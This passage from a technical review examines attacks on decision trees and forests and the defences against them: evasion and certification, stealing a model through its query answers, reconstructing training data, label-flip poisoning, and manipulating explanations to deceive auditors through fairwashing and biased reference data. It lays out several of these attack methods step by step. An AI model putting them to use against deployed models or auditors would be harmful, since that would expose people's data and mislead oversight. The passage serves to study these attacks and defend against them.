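|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.3 s |
| Forest with Chen's rule | 0.76 | 0.73 | 2.2 s |
| GROOT forest | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2.5 s |
| Boosted trees with Chen's rule | 0.74 | 0.41 | 3.1 s |
| Robust Boost | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2,823 s |

Robust Boost trains boosted trees that each have a single split, with a proven limit on what an attacker can do. It was the most robust of the methods compared, but the GROOT forest was nearly as robust and took a thousandth of the time.

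These figures are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. Gerlach and colleagues chose an edit size meant to change about 10 per cent of an ordinary forest's correct predictions, but the ordinary forest in this comparison lost 87 per cent of them, so the fraud result evidently depends heavily on the forest's tuning. They also warn that a model can become robust by giving most cases the majority label, because an attacker cannot evade a model that gives every case the same label. On census data, by contrast, the attack lowered the ordinary forest's accuracy only from 0.85 to 0.84, which left robust training almost nothing to improve.

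*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested detectors of attacks in network traffic. When each feature could change only within set limits, a random forest still caught 99.8 per cent of the altered attacks and XGBoost 99.3 per cent, without any special training. The method used to alter the attacks tries only the two ends of each feature's allowed range, so it might miss a narrow interval between thresholds where evasion would succeed. An exact search like the one Kantchelian and colleagues designed confirmed that the detectors were robust within the limits, but it did not show why. The same type of model can thus be very easy to evade on digits and very hard to evade on network traffic, so a bank has to test its own model with the edits its applicants could make.

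*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) returned to adding altered examples to the training data, this time equal to a quarter of the training set. XGBoost lost only 0.001 in accuracy on clean data, but its accuracy under an attack called ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928. ZOO estimates a slope from very small changes to the input, and a tree's output is flat almost everywhere, so the 0.977 partly reflected that ZOO couldn't find a direction in which to change the input. On phishing data, the added examples made a random forest more vulnerable to moderate-sized edits.

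### Checking a finished tree

Exact search finds the smallest edit that changes the prediction for one input at a time, using a simple measure of size. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, 2020) presents TreeCert, which checks a trained tree against an attacker with a budget and a list of permitted edits. On census data, for example, raising a reported capital gain by 200 uses 5 units of the budget, and raising weekly working hours by one uses 10. A budget of 20 allows two extra hours, or one extra hour and two increases in capital gain.

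A tree and its attacker are both easy to write as short programs made of "if" statements. TreeCert joins the two programs and uses abstract interpretation, the technique behind the poisoning certificates for single trees, to calculate the range of values that each feature could have after the attack. If every leaf that these ranges can reach has the correct label, no permitted attack can change the answer. As with those certificates, the ranges cover every possible value but may be wider than necessary, so TreeCert never misses an attack but sometimes reports one that is impossible.

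The table compares its upper limit on the error rate with the true error under the strongest attack, for the largest budget tested on each dataset. The last column comes from the size of the majority class.

| Data | Error without attack | True error under attack | TreeCert's limit | Error if every case gets the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| House prices | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
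| Wine quality | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The limits are close to the true values. On the census data, TreeCert always finished within an hour, while listing the relevant attacks took more than 12 hours once the budget reached 100. The wine tree is a bad choice wherever people can make these edits, because under attack it does slightly worse than a rule that ignores the wine.

TreeCert's tests covered single trees. For ensembles, Gerlach and colleagues found that exact checking time grows roughly exponentially with tree depth and the number of trees. For the forests with the fastest robust training, checking took 10 to 100 times as long as training.

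### Robust inputs and robust training data

A tree that withstands edited inputs may still be easy to poison, and vice versa. Evasion changes the input to a finished tree T, so the relevant comparison is between T(x) and T(x′). Poisoning changes the data given to the learning procedure L but keeps the input the same, so the comparison is between L(D)(x) and L(D′)(x).

An applicant who earns 29.99 can cross the root test's income threshold by reporting 30.01, even if the test's split margin is wide enough to survive 100 flipped labels. In the ten-case example, suppose A and B are facts that the bank verifies, such as citizenship. Applicants then can't change either one, but someone who flips the label of case 9 still changes the root and the prediction for every applicant with A=0 and B=1.

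Robust training still chooses the single split with the best worst-case score, so a small change in the training data can still change the choice when two splits score closely. One flipped label changes the impurity of every possible arrangement of the examples by less than 2/n. It therefore changes the worst case by less than 2/n too, and the earlier bound on split margins still applies. Among the 80 borrowers, debt scores better than income by 0.068. One flip changes that gap by less than 4/80 = 0.05, so it can't make income the better split, but the bound doesn't rule out two flips doing so.

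Training a tree to resist attack may also make it less sensitive to small changes in its training data. Chen and colleagues found that robust trees were sometimes more accurate on clean data than ordinary ones, and suggest that thresholds in regions with few data points are less sensitive to random noise in the training features. That would help with careless measurement but gives no protection against an attacker who changes labels.

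### Copying a tree through its answers

An attacker can easily find the smallest edit that changes the tree's decision only if they know the thresholds. A bank that keeps its tree secret can still reveal them by answering queries, for example through a website that gives instant loan decisions.

Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how to recover a tree from its answers. Many services return a confidence score along with the label, and the combination often identifies a single leaf. Their attack uses it like a name tag:

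1. Send a random input and note which leaf answers.
2. Change one feature at a time. If the leaf changes between two values, halve the interval repeatedly until the threshold is known to the desired precision.
3. Record the ranges that keep the input in this leaf.
4. Use the values just outside those ranges to reach new leaves, and repeat until no new leaf appears.

Finding a threshold on an income between 0 and 100 to a precision of 0.001 takes about 17 halvings. A faster version works on BigML, a commercial service that accepted inputs with missing values. When a test needed a missing value, the service answered from that node, so an attacker could start with an empty input and uncover the tree from the root down. The table shows the results for four public trees, including the share of test cases on which the copy agreed with the original.

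| Tree | Leaves | Distinct answers | Complete inputs: queries | Agreement | Inputs with blanks: queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100% | 1,150 | 100% |
| Tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% | 29,609 | 100% |
| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.5% | 4,013 | 100% |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.2% | 21,808 | 99.7% |

The attack on the German credit tree also worked against the live service and took about ten and a half minutes. Logistic regressions were easier to copy than trees. With d features and a full probability output, a logistic regression takes only d + 1 queries to copy, 41 on average in the same study, because each answer gives one equation for the unknown weights.

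The copies were poorest where many leaves gave the same answer, which suggests that a bank could protect its tree by returning less detail. Suppose the website returns only "repays" or "defaults". In the two-test tree, an attacker who starts from an income of 50 and a debt of 3 can change either feature alone without changing the label, so the search finds neither threshold. But a second search from an income of 20 and a debt of 9 finds both. Less detailed answers make the attacker do more work, and in a large tree they may hide some of the tests.

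Pruning makes a tree easier to steal, because a tree with fewer leaves takes fewer queries to copy. A limit on queries per customer is more useful against someone who wants the whole tree, but it does little against an applicant who needs only one nearby threshold. Restricting the answers also fails if the attacker can observe the computer that runs the model. *TrEEStealer* (2026) describes an attack on trees inside enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor. The attack uses traces that the computation leaves outside the enclave. For a given number of queries, it copied all but one of the trees in the comparison more accurately than the attack by Tramèr and colleagues.

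### Explanations that reveal the thresholds

Some lenders give a refused applicant a counterfactual explanation, which says what would have changed the decision, such as "with a debt of 5 you would have been approved". This can be useful to the applicant, but it also reveals in one answer a threshold that an attacker would otherwise need many queries to find.

An explanation that gives the nearest input with a different prediction also reveals where no threshold changes the prediction. Suppose the applicant who earns 20 and owes 9 learns that the nearest approval needs a debt of 5, and that the bank measures distance by the largest change to any feature. No approval can be closer than 4, so an attacker knows that everyone with an income between 16 and 24 and a debt between 5 and 13 gets "defaults", and can use the next query elsewhere.

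*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) used such explanations to build accurate copies of models trained on real data, even with few queries. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents an attack on trees and tree ensembles that uses nearest counterfactuals to build a functionally equivalent copy, one that gives the same label for every possible input. Tramèr and colleagues had already made exact copies of single trees in which each leaf had its own answer, so the main advance is the extension to ensembles. The study also gives an upper limit on how many more queries the attack needs than the best possible strategy.

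The guarantee depends on the explanations being the nearest ones. A bank could round them, for example by telling an applicant to reduce the debt to 4 when 5 would be enough. This hides the exact threshold but asks applicants to repay more than they need to. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* leaves open how well privacy methods for counterfactuals would resist the attack.

### Recovering the training data

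A thief who copies a tree gets the bank's rules. The saved model can also reveal information about the customers' records, because programs often store in it how many training examples of each class reached each leaf.

In the ten-case example, the fully grown tree that tests A first has three leaves. One holds four plus cases with A=1 and B=1, another holds one plus and one minus case with A=1 and B=0, and the last holds four minus cases with A=0. These leaves give every value in the table except B for the last four cases. Suppose the forest also contains a tree that tests only B, and its leaf for B=1 holds four plus cases and one minus. The first tree has no minus case with A=1 and B=1, so the minus case in that leaf must have A=0. The other three minus cases with A=0 must then have B=0. An attacker with both trees can therefore reconstruct the entire table except the order of its rows.

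*Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) automates this kind of reasoning. Their program searches for the most likely dataset that fits all the trees in a forest, using only information that common software such as scikit-learn provides. The problem is NP-hard, but they report that constraint programming, which rules out impossible values step by step, solves it at a useful scale. When every tree was trained on all the rows and used random subsets of the features, they could recover the data completely, even from a few trees. When the trees were trained on bootstrap samples, they still recovered most of it.

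Bootstrap sampling makes the attack harder because the attacker also has to work out how often each row appears in each tree's sample. But each row is still used to train about 63 per cent of the trees, which gives the attacker plenty of evidence about it. That evidence varies from tree to tree because the randomness that makes a forest more accurate also makes its trees split the same rows differently.

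A single pruned tree reveals less. If a leaf holds 50 applicants who share an income range and a debt range, the tree does not show which of them earned 22 and which earned 28. Publishing the tree with only its labels, and not the counts, hides more but makes the model less informative to readers. Neither pruning nor removing the counts guarantees privacy, because a leaf may still describe one unusual person.

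Differential privacy does give one. It requires a training procedure M with enough randomness that, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's row, and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Here ε is the privacy budget, and a small value means that the published model would have been almost as likely without that person's data. One way to publish the counts in a tree's leaves is to add random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε to each count. With ε = 1, this noise hardly matters in a leaf with 300 defaulters and 200 repayers, but it can easily reverse the majority in a leaf with three defaulters and two repayers. The program must also choose the tree's tests with some randomness, since they too depend on the data.

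In a forest, the noise grows quickly with the number of trees when they all learn from the same rows. If 100 trees share a total budget of 1 equally, each has a budget of 0.01, and the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 141. Training each tree on separate rows avoids dividing the budget, but leaves each tree with a hundredth of the data. Either way, differential privacy protects only the people in the training data, so an applicant can still use the published thresholds for evasion.

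## What can a person detect by reading a tree, and what stays hidden?

A published tree helps people who want to copy or evade it, but it also lets customers, auditors and the bank's own staff look for faults. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for models that people can read. She argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use such models from the start, rather than explain a complex model with a second, simpler one, as many researchers try to do.

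Rudin argues that a readable model provides its own explanation. The path that an applicant follows through a tree is the calculation that produced the label, while a second model built to explain the first only approximates it. Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. She writes that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tables with meaningful features, once someone has prepared the data. For example, US courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, yet three short rules about age and past crimes are about as accurate. Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries, about 73 per cent of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

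Rudin's claim about accuracy is older than the tabular foundation models that now perform best on many tables, so a bank should measure the difference on its own data. Another of her points holds whichever model performs best. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The team improved performance more by interpreting the results, correcting problems in the data and training again.

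### What a reader can spot

Some faults are easy to see in a printed tree. If the law forbids a bank from using nationality, anyone can search the tree for a test on it. A reader can also notice a missing factor. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They could see the omission at once if the model were readable.

Even if the bank finds no forbidden test, the tree may still use the same information through another feature. In all the datasets that Rudin used to study repeat offending, age and criminal history were correlated with race, so a tree that never tests race can still treat racial groups differently. Retraining can also replace a test with one on a correlated feature, so the bank has to search the tree again after each retraining.

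A reader who knows the subject can spot a split that affects the prediction in an implausible way. For example, a bank's tree might predict "repays" for incomes between 40 and 60 and "defaults" for incomes above 60, with everything else equal. A program can search the whole tree for pairs of leaves where a higher income alone changes the prediction from "repays" to "defaults". The bank can also forbid such splits during training.

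If the printed tree includes the number of training examples in each leaf, a reader can find rules based on very few cases. If half the loan applicants in some part of the data default, a leaf with three of these applicants has a one in eight chance of containing only defaulters. Among 200 such leaves, about 25 would contain only defaulters by chance.

The counts can also expose a simple backdoor. In the earlier example, two planted records among 40 defaulters created a leaf that labels loans of exactly 5,037 as "repays". An auditor who sees two tests isolating a single loan amount, and only two examples in the resulting leaf, has good reason to ask where those records came from.

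The best-known fault that people found by reading a model was in a medical one. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but a model made of readable rules, trained on the same data, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

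The rule was correct for past patients because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat at home, it might have sent home some of its most vulnerable patients. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it could have learned the same pattern and others that nobody could see.

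The doctors recognised this fault because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If the data had contained an equally misleading rule that agreed with medical opinion, they would have had no reason to question it.

### A false label can leave no visible trace

A tree can look ordinary after an attack, as the ten-case example shows. Suppose A means the applicant has kept the same job for two years, B means the applicant owns a home, and plus means "repays". A and B are both plausible signs of a reliable borrower. The table compares the one-split tree trained on the original labels with the one trained after someone flips the label of case 5.

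| | Original labels | Case 5 flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for "repays" | Same job for two years | Owns a home |
| "Repays" leaf: examples with that label | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| "Defaults" leaf: examples with that label | 4 of 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Accuracy on its own training data | 90% | 90% |
| Weighted Gini impurity | 0.167 | 0.160 |

The second tree makes as much sense as the first, and its split is slightly purer. Its only training error is case 9, so a reviewer who investigates that error will be checking a correct label. The mislabeled example is in the "defaults" leaf, where all five examples have the same label.

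Accuracy on honest data may not reveal the attack either. If a program searches for the tree with the fewest training errors, the earlier bound on Rashomon sets applies. With 10 flipped labels among 1,000 examples, the tree it chooses makes at most 20 more errors on the honest labels than the best possible tree. A bank could easily attribute that loss of at most two percentage points to chance.

An attacker may need even fewer flips to put a particular rival tree ahead of the best one. If the rival makes eight more errors, five well-chosen flips are enough. A third tree might then beat both, but the attacker has many rivals to choose from when thousands of trees are nearly equal, as in the home-equity data.

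Models that predict equally well can also imply very different reasons for the same outcomes. Edelhertz and colleagues describe an example by Biecek and colleagues (2024), who built four models of different kinds with identical predictive performance. Each implied a different relationship among the features. A reader who sees only one of these models can judge whether the relationship it implies is plausible, but not whether the data favoured it over the others.

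### Tests that make no difference

Even a tree that no one has tampered with can mislead a reader about why it gave a particular label. The fully grown version of the original ten-case tree predicts "repays" only for applicants who have both a steady job (A) and a home (B). Someone with a steady job but no home follows the path "A=1, then B=0" to "defaults". Anyone without a home gets that label, with or without a steady job, so the test on A has no effect on this applicant's result.

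Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call such a feature redundant on that path. They give a way to remove redundant features from the explanation without changing the tree:

1. Take one feature on the path and allow it to have any value.
2. Check whether an applicant who still meets the other conditions could reach a leaf with a different label.
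3. If so, keep the feature. If not, drop it.
4. Repeat with the next feature, leaving out those already dropped.

A path in a decision tree can include tests that aren't needed to determine the label. In one published tree that predicts the outcome of tic-tac-toe games, a path tests five squares, but the contents of two of them are enough. The program that built this tree searches for small, accurate trees because people should find them easier to read. Removing unneeded tests from a path's explanation takes negligible time in practice, even though the shortest possible explanation can be hard to find.

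For some rules, every accurate tree contains a path with more tests than are needed to justify the decision. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. A tree has to check the signs one after another, so an applicant who has only the last sign follows a path with ten tests. The first nine tests show that the other signs are absent, but the last sign alone is enough for a refusal. With m signs, the longest path to a refusal has m tests, of which only one is needed.

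Izza and colleagues measured how often redundant features occur in trees limited to six levels. The table shows some of their results.

| Data | Paths in the tree | Paths with a redundant feature | Average share of redundant features on those paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car evaluation | 22 | 86% | 45% |
| Lending | 23 | 73% | 25% |
| German credit | 13 | 38% | 29% |
| Bank | 57 | 5% | 18% |
| Handwritten digits | 61 | 0% | – |

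The problem varies greatly between datasets, and searching for the best small tree does not remove it. In published examples of such trees, between 55 and 75 per cent of the paths had a redundant feature. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) found a redundant feature even in a textbook tree with only two tests.

A redundant feature can make a refused applicant think that a useless remedy, such as changing jobs, would help. If the feature is forbidden, an auditor may think it decided a case that it did not affect. The auditor should still object to the test, because it may affect decisions on other paths.

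Removing redundant features also hides some structural instability, but not all of it. The ten-case tree trained after the flip tests B first and, when fully grown, makes the same predictions as the original. For an applicant with a steady job and no home, removing redundant features leaves the same reason in both trees, the missing home. For an applicant with neither, it leaves only the missing job in the original tree and only the missing home in the new one, each a valid but incomplete reason.

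A tree's size also limits what a reader can detect. A full tree of depth 6 has 64 paths, which a patient auditor can read. At depth 10 there are 1,024, which would take about 17 hours at one minute each. A trigger in one leaf out of a thousand is visible in principle, but an auditor who samples 50 leaves has only a 5 per cent chance of seeing it. The 2021 version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports that Lage and colleagues tested laypeople on decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules, and found that the size of the model affected how well people could work out its predictions.

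### Do people notice the errors of a transparent model?

That paper reports the largest direct test of this question, with 3,800 participants in four experiments. In its first version, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Every participant saw the same apartments, and those who had a model nearly always saw the same predictions. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its full formula or only its output. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of these four groups and in a fifth group without a model.

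The models were linear, not trees. They added a fixed amount for each feature, including $350,000 per bathroom, so they overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who saw the formula had the cause of the error on screen.

These participants corrected the model's inflated price less in their own estimates than those who saw only the output. A difference this large would appear by chance only about three times in a thousand. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 750 new participants, scaling prices down to a tenth in case New York's high prices had confused people, and found the same result.

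People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw only the eight-feature model's output (0.25 points more on a five-point scale), but this difference did not appear in the second experiment. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model's advice no more closely than the eight-feature group did, even though they would have done better by following it.

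Two further experiments suggest why people missed the error. In the third, 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who later saw the formula were no longer worse at correcting the mistake than those who didn't. In the fourth, a message pointing out unusual apartments also removed the difference. The 2021 version suggests that the formula's details may have distracted people from the odd apartment, or that people who could predict the model's price may have used it as a starting point for their own. A bank could likewise have loan officers judge an application before they see the tree's label, and have a program flag unusual applicants.

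These results do not transfer directly to trees. A linear formula shows every weight at once, while a loan officer needs to read only one path of a tree. The participants were laypeople hired online, and a model developer might do better, although the same paper cites a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists trusted two interpretability tools too much and misused them. The experiments also measured whether people corrected a bad prediction, not whether they understood its cause. Finding a false training label is harder still, because the person checking doesn't see the training data.

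More recent user studies leave this question open. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) uses decision trees and logistic regression to examine what people assume when an explanation leaves something unspecified. For example, someone who learns that an income below 30 led to a refusal may assume that 35 would have led to approval, though the path does not show what happens at 35. Because both models are transparent, the researchers could check that each explanation was accurate and so distinguish a reader's misunderstanding from a faulty explanation.

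*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested how well 25 people could answer questions about plots of additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature. It measured correct answers, ease of use and confidence, but not whether people noticed a fault in a model. All participants saw the new type of model before an older type, so the order may have affected the comparison. Neither study tested whether people can tell a poisoned tree from a clean one.

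### Checks that add to reading

A bank can check how far to trust a test by retraining the tree on parts of the data and counting how often the test reappears. Edelhertz and colleagues quote advice from Murdoch and colleagues (2019) against interpreting parts of a model that reasonable changes to the data would alter. A root test that reappears in 95 of 100 retrained trees deserves more weight in an explanation than one that reappears in 40.

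In the ten-case example, one can test stability by training a one-split tree on each of the 252 possible halves of the data and counting how often each split appears at the root. A stable root is not evidence that the labels are true.

| Root of the retrained tree | Original labels | Case 5 flipped |
|---|---|---|
| A | 138 | 35 |
| B | 57 | 122 |
| A and B tie | 55 | 89 |
| No split, because all labels agree | 2 | 6 |

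The original root wins outright in 55 per cent of the halves, and the root chosen after the flip wins in 48 per cent. An auditor has only one of these columns, and either one shows a leading test with a strong competitor, so the auditor cannot tell whether someone has changed a label.

Retraining can also show which training examples have the most influence. Edelhertz and colleagues describe a measure by Grandvalet that scores each training example by the share of predictions that change when it is removed. In the ten-case example after the flip, with ties between splits going to A, deleting either case 5 or case 10 changes three of the ten predictions, and no other deletion changes any. The auditor then has to check only those two labels against the bank's payment records, and one of them is the false label.

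The same check on the original data flags case 9, whose label is correct. An auditor can therefore use a high score to choose which examples to examine, but needs the outside record to determine whether a label is wrong. The check also misses the attack if ties go to B, because no single deletion then changes the tree trained after the flip, and every example scores zero.

An attacker can also flip more labels than necessary to evade a check that removes one example at a time. Three flips are enough to reverse a leaf with five examples, but if the attacker flips four, the wrong label keeps its majority whichever example the auditor removes. Removing whole groups of rows, such as everything from one supplier, works better if the false rows share a source and the bank has recorded it.

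A simpler check is to trace a leaf back to its training examples. The bank stores an identifier for each row, finds the rows behind a suspicious leaf, and compares them with contracts and payment records. It should also check rows whose labels match the leaf's, because the false label in the ten-case example was in one of those rows. If five of the 50 rows in a leaf are false, a random sample of ten has a 69 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only one is false, the chance falls to 20 per cent.

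Checking labels doesn't reveal clean-label backdoors, because the planted files have correct labels. An investigator who traces a leaf to those files has to ask why so many of them share the same unusual values.

### Separate legal duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets separate requirements for readability and security in high-risk systems. These include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, but not those for detecting financial fraud. Article 13, on transparency, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions.

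Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must address threats that include data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Publishing a readable tree could help a bank's supplier meet Article 13, but would not show that the supplier had protected the training data. Article 13 overlaps with Article 15 in requiring instructions that state the level of robustness and cybersecurity the provider has tested.

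These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

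## Can explanations of forests and other complex models be manipulated?

A forest can be too big to read, so banks and auditors use programs that summarise what it does. Researchers call these summaries post-hoc explanations because they are made after the model is trained. They can mislead by accident, and a company can also use them to deceive an auditor.

### Three ways to summarise a model

SHAP, the method that helped attackers choose features for a backdoor, works out each feature's contribution to a prediction by comparing an applicant x with a reference case z. The contributions of the d features add up to the difference between the two predictions:

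φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(z)

The program replaces the reference case's feature values with the applicant's, one at a time, and records how much the prediction changes at each step. A feature's contribution is the average change in the prediction when its value is replaced, taken over every possible order of the features. In practice, the program also averages over many reference cases.

The tree with two tests from the discussion of evasion predicts "repays" for anyone who earns more than 30 thousand, and for anyone else who owes at most 5 thousand. If "repays" counts as 1 and "defaults" as 0, an applicant who earns 20 thousand and owes 9 thousand gets 0. The table gives an explanation of this result for each of three reference cases, all of which get 1.

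| Reference case | Contribution of income | Contribution of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Earns 50, owes 9 | −1 | 0 |
| Earns 20, owes 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Earns 50, owes 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

All three calculations are exact and use the same tree, so whoever picks the reference cases can influence which feature appears to matter.

A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. To find its height at an income of 20, the program takes a table of N reference applicants, sets everyone's income to 20, leaves their other features alone and averages the predictions. For any value v, the height is

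(1/N) Σ f(xᵢ with the chosen feature set to v)

If six of ten reference applicants owe at most 5, the plot for this tree is at 0.6 for incomes up to 30 and at 1 for higher incomes. If all ten owe at most 5, the plot is flat at 1, as though income made no difference.

A surrogate tree is a single decision tree that imitates a forest. It is trained on the forest's predictions for many cases instead of on real outcomes. Its fidelity is the share of cases on which it agrees with the forest.

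### One forest, many surrogate trees

Programs usually build a surrogate tree with the same greedy procedure as any other tree, so it has the same instability. Two people who use different samples of cases to explain the same forest can get different explanations.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, point out that surrogates also have an advantage. A bank can't obtain more past borrowers at will, but it can run as many artificial cases through its forest as it likes. Their program makes artificial cases by adding small random changes to real ones, and works out at each node how many it needs:

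1. Generate artificial cases that reach the node and record the forest's predictions for them.
2. Find the split with the best Gini score.
3. For each rival split, estimate the probability that a new sample of the same size would put the rival ahead.
4. Accept the best split if these probabilities add up to less than a chosen limit, such as 10 per cent. Otherwise, generate more cases and return to step 2.

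The estimate in step 3 depends on the margin Δ between the two splits. With n cases, this margin varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about σ/√n, where σ depends on the two splits. The old and the new sample both vary, which doubles the variance, so the best split is safe from one rival if

Δ > z√(2σ²/n)

For a limit of 10 per cent, z is 1.28. If the margin is halved, the program needs four times as many cases. If 1,000 cases leave a 30 per cent chance of a reversal, it needs about 6,000 to reduce the chance to 10 per cent. No sample is large enough to separate two splits that truly tie. The program therefore stops at a maximum number of cases (500,000 in the main experiments) and takes whichever split is ahead.

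Zhou and colleagues trained one forest on each of eight datasets and imitated each forest 100 times. For comparison, they built ordinary surrogates from a fixed sample nine times as large as the training data. The table shows how many different trees they got on four of the datasets, counting two trees as different if any feature or threshold differed.

| Data | Different trees, fixed sample | Different trees, adaptive sample | Copies of the most common tree, adaptive sample |
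|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| Car evaluation | 70 | 41 | 13 |

On the depression data, every fixed sample gave a different tree. The adaptive method gave the same tree 86 times, but some splits needed 500,000 artificial cases to imitate a forest trained on answers from only a few hundred people.

The two kinds of surrogate matched the forest's predictions about equally often, so a good fidelity score doesn't show that another sample would give the same tree. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues published a longer version, *Approximation trees*, in which larger samples also made surrogates of a neural network more reproducible.

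The method deals only with the random choice of artificial cases. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether a forest trained on slightly different data would lead to a different surrogate. A bank that retrains its forest might therefore still have to give customers a new explanation.

A dishonest bank could also exploit instability by drawing 100 samples, building 100 different trees and showing an auditor one that never tests nationality. A forbidden feature may be easy to hide this way if it matters only near the bottom of the tree, where the tests vary most. In the surrogate that Zhou and colleagues built for COMPAS data, race appeared in one of 15 tests, in the lowest row.

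### Fair-looking rules for an unfair forest

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program that a company could use to search for a surrogate that makes its model look good. They use "fairwashing" to mean creating the false impression that a model respects ethical values.

They trained one forest on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and another on criminal records from Florida to predict who will reoffend. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the positive label. Their program then looked for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

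(1 − β) × disagreement with the forest + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

A higher β gives more weight to looking fair and less to imitating the forest, while λ penalises long lists. Aïvodji and colleagues tried 12 combinations of the two settings on each dataset and collected 50 lists from each. They then chose the list with the highest fidelity among those at most half as unfair as the forest.

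| Data | Unfairness of the forest | Unfairness of the rule list | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, by gender | 0.13 | 0.058 | 91% |
| Repeat offending, by race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 75% |

An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the census forest and as the least important in the rule list.

A high-fidelity surrogate can still make a forest look much more or less fair than it is, because the surrogate needs to differ from the forest on only a few people. Suppose a third of a bank's applicants are women, and the forest's approval rate for women is 13 percentage points lower than for men. A surrogate that copies the forest but approves an extra 13 per cent of all the women shows no gap, yet it still agrees with the forest on almost 96 per cent of applicants.

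The program can also produce an explanation for one person. For each of 2,634 women whom the census forest had given the lower income label, the program found a rule list that gave her the same label and showed no unfairness among the people most similar to her. These two conditions are easy to meet, because a list that gives everyone nearby the lower label satisfies both.

A company needs only a set of cases and the model's predictions for them to use this method. Aïvodji and colleagues also found fair-looking rule lists for boosted trees, a neural network and a support vector machine.

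### Changing the data behind an explanation

A company can also change the reference data instead of the model. *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, 2021) does this with partial dependence plots. The paper's program starts with copies of the real table. It repeatedly adds random changes, swaps columns between copies and keeps the copies whose plots are closest to the shape the attacker wants. It never changes the plotted feature, so someone who checks only that column will find nothing wrong.

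On heart disease data, researchers could make a support vector machine's plot for age rise or fall by changing just two other features. They also produced one table that hid the influence of sex on the model's predictions and another that exaggerated it.

They then tested how much they could change the plots of different models. The table shows the average squared change for the tree-based models on the heart data, in millionths, and its square root, in percentage points.

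| Model | Average squared change (millionths) | Typical change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single deep tree | 798 | 2.8 |
| Boosted trees | 77 | 0.9 |
| Random forest | 20 | 0.4 |

The single tree was the most vulnerable model on these data, but even its plot moved by only a few percentage points. Going from 10 to 320 trees lowered the forest's score from 62 to 13 but raised the boosted model's from 1 to 321. Averaging probably protects the forest because a changed reference case may cross a threshold in one tree but not in the others.

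This attack assumes that the attacker can query the model and control the data the auditor uses, and that the auditor does not have the original table. Baniecki and Biecek (2022) applied the same idea to SHAP values in *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations*, using health and financial data.

An auditor who has some of the original records may notice changed rows, so Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) used only genuine ones in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*. In their scenario, an auditor has the model's prediction for every person in the data and has found a gap between two groups. The company claims that legitimate factors explain the gap and, for privacy reasons, supplies complete records for only a sample of people. The auditor uses this sample to calculate SHAP values.

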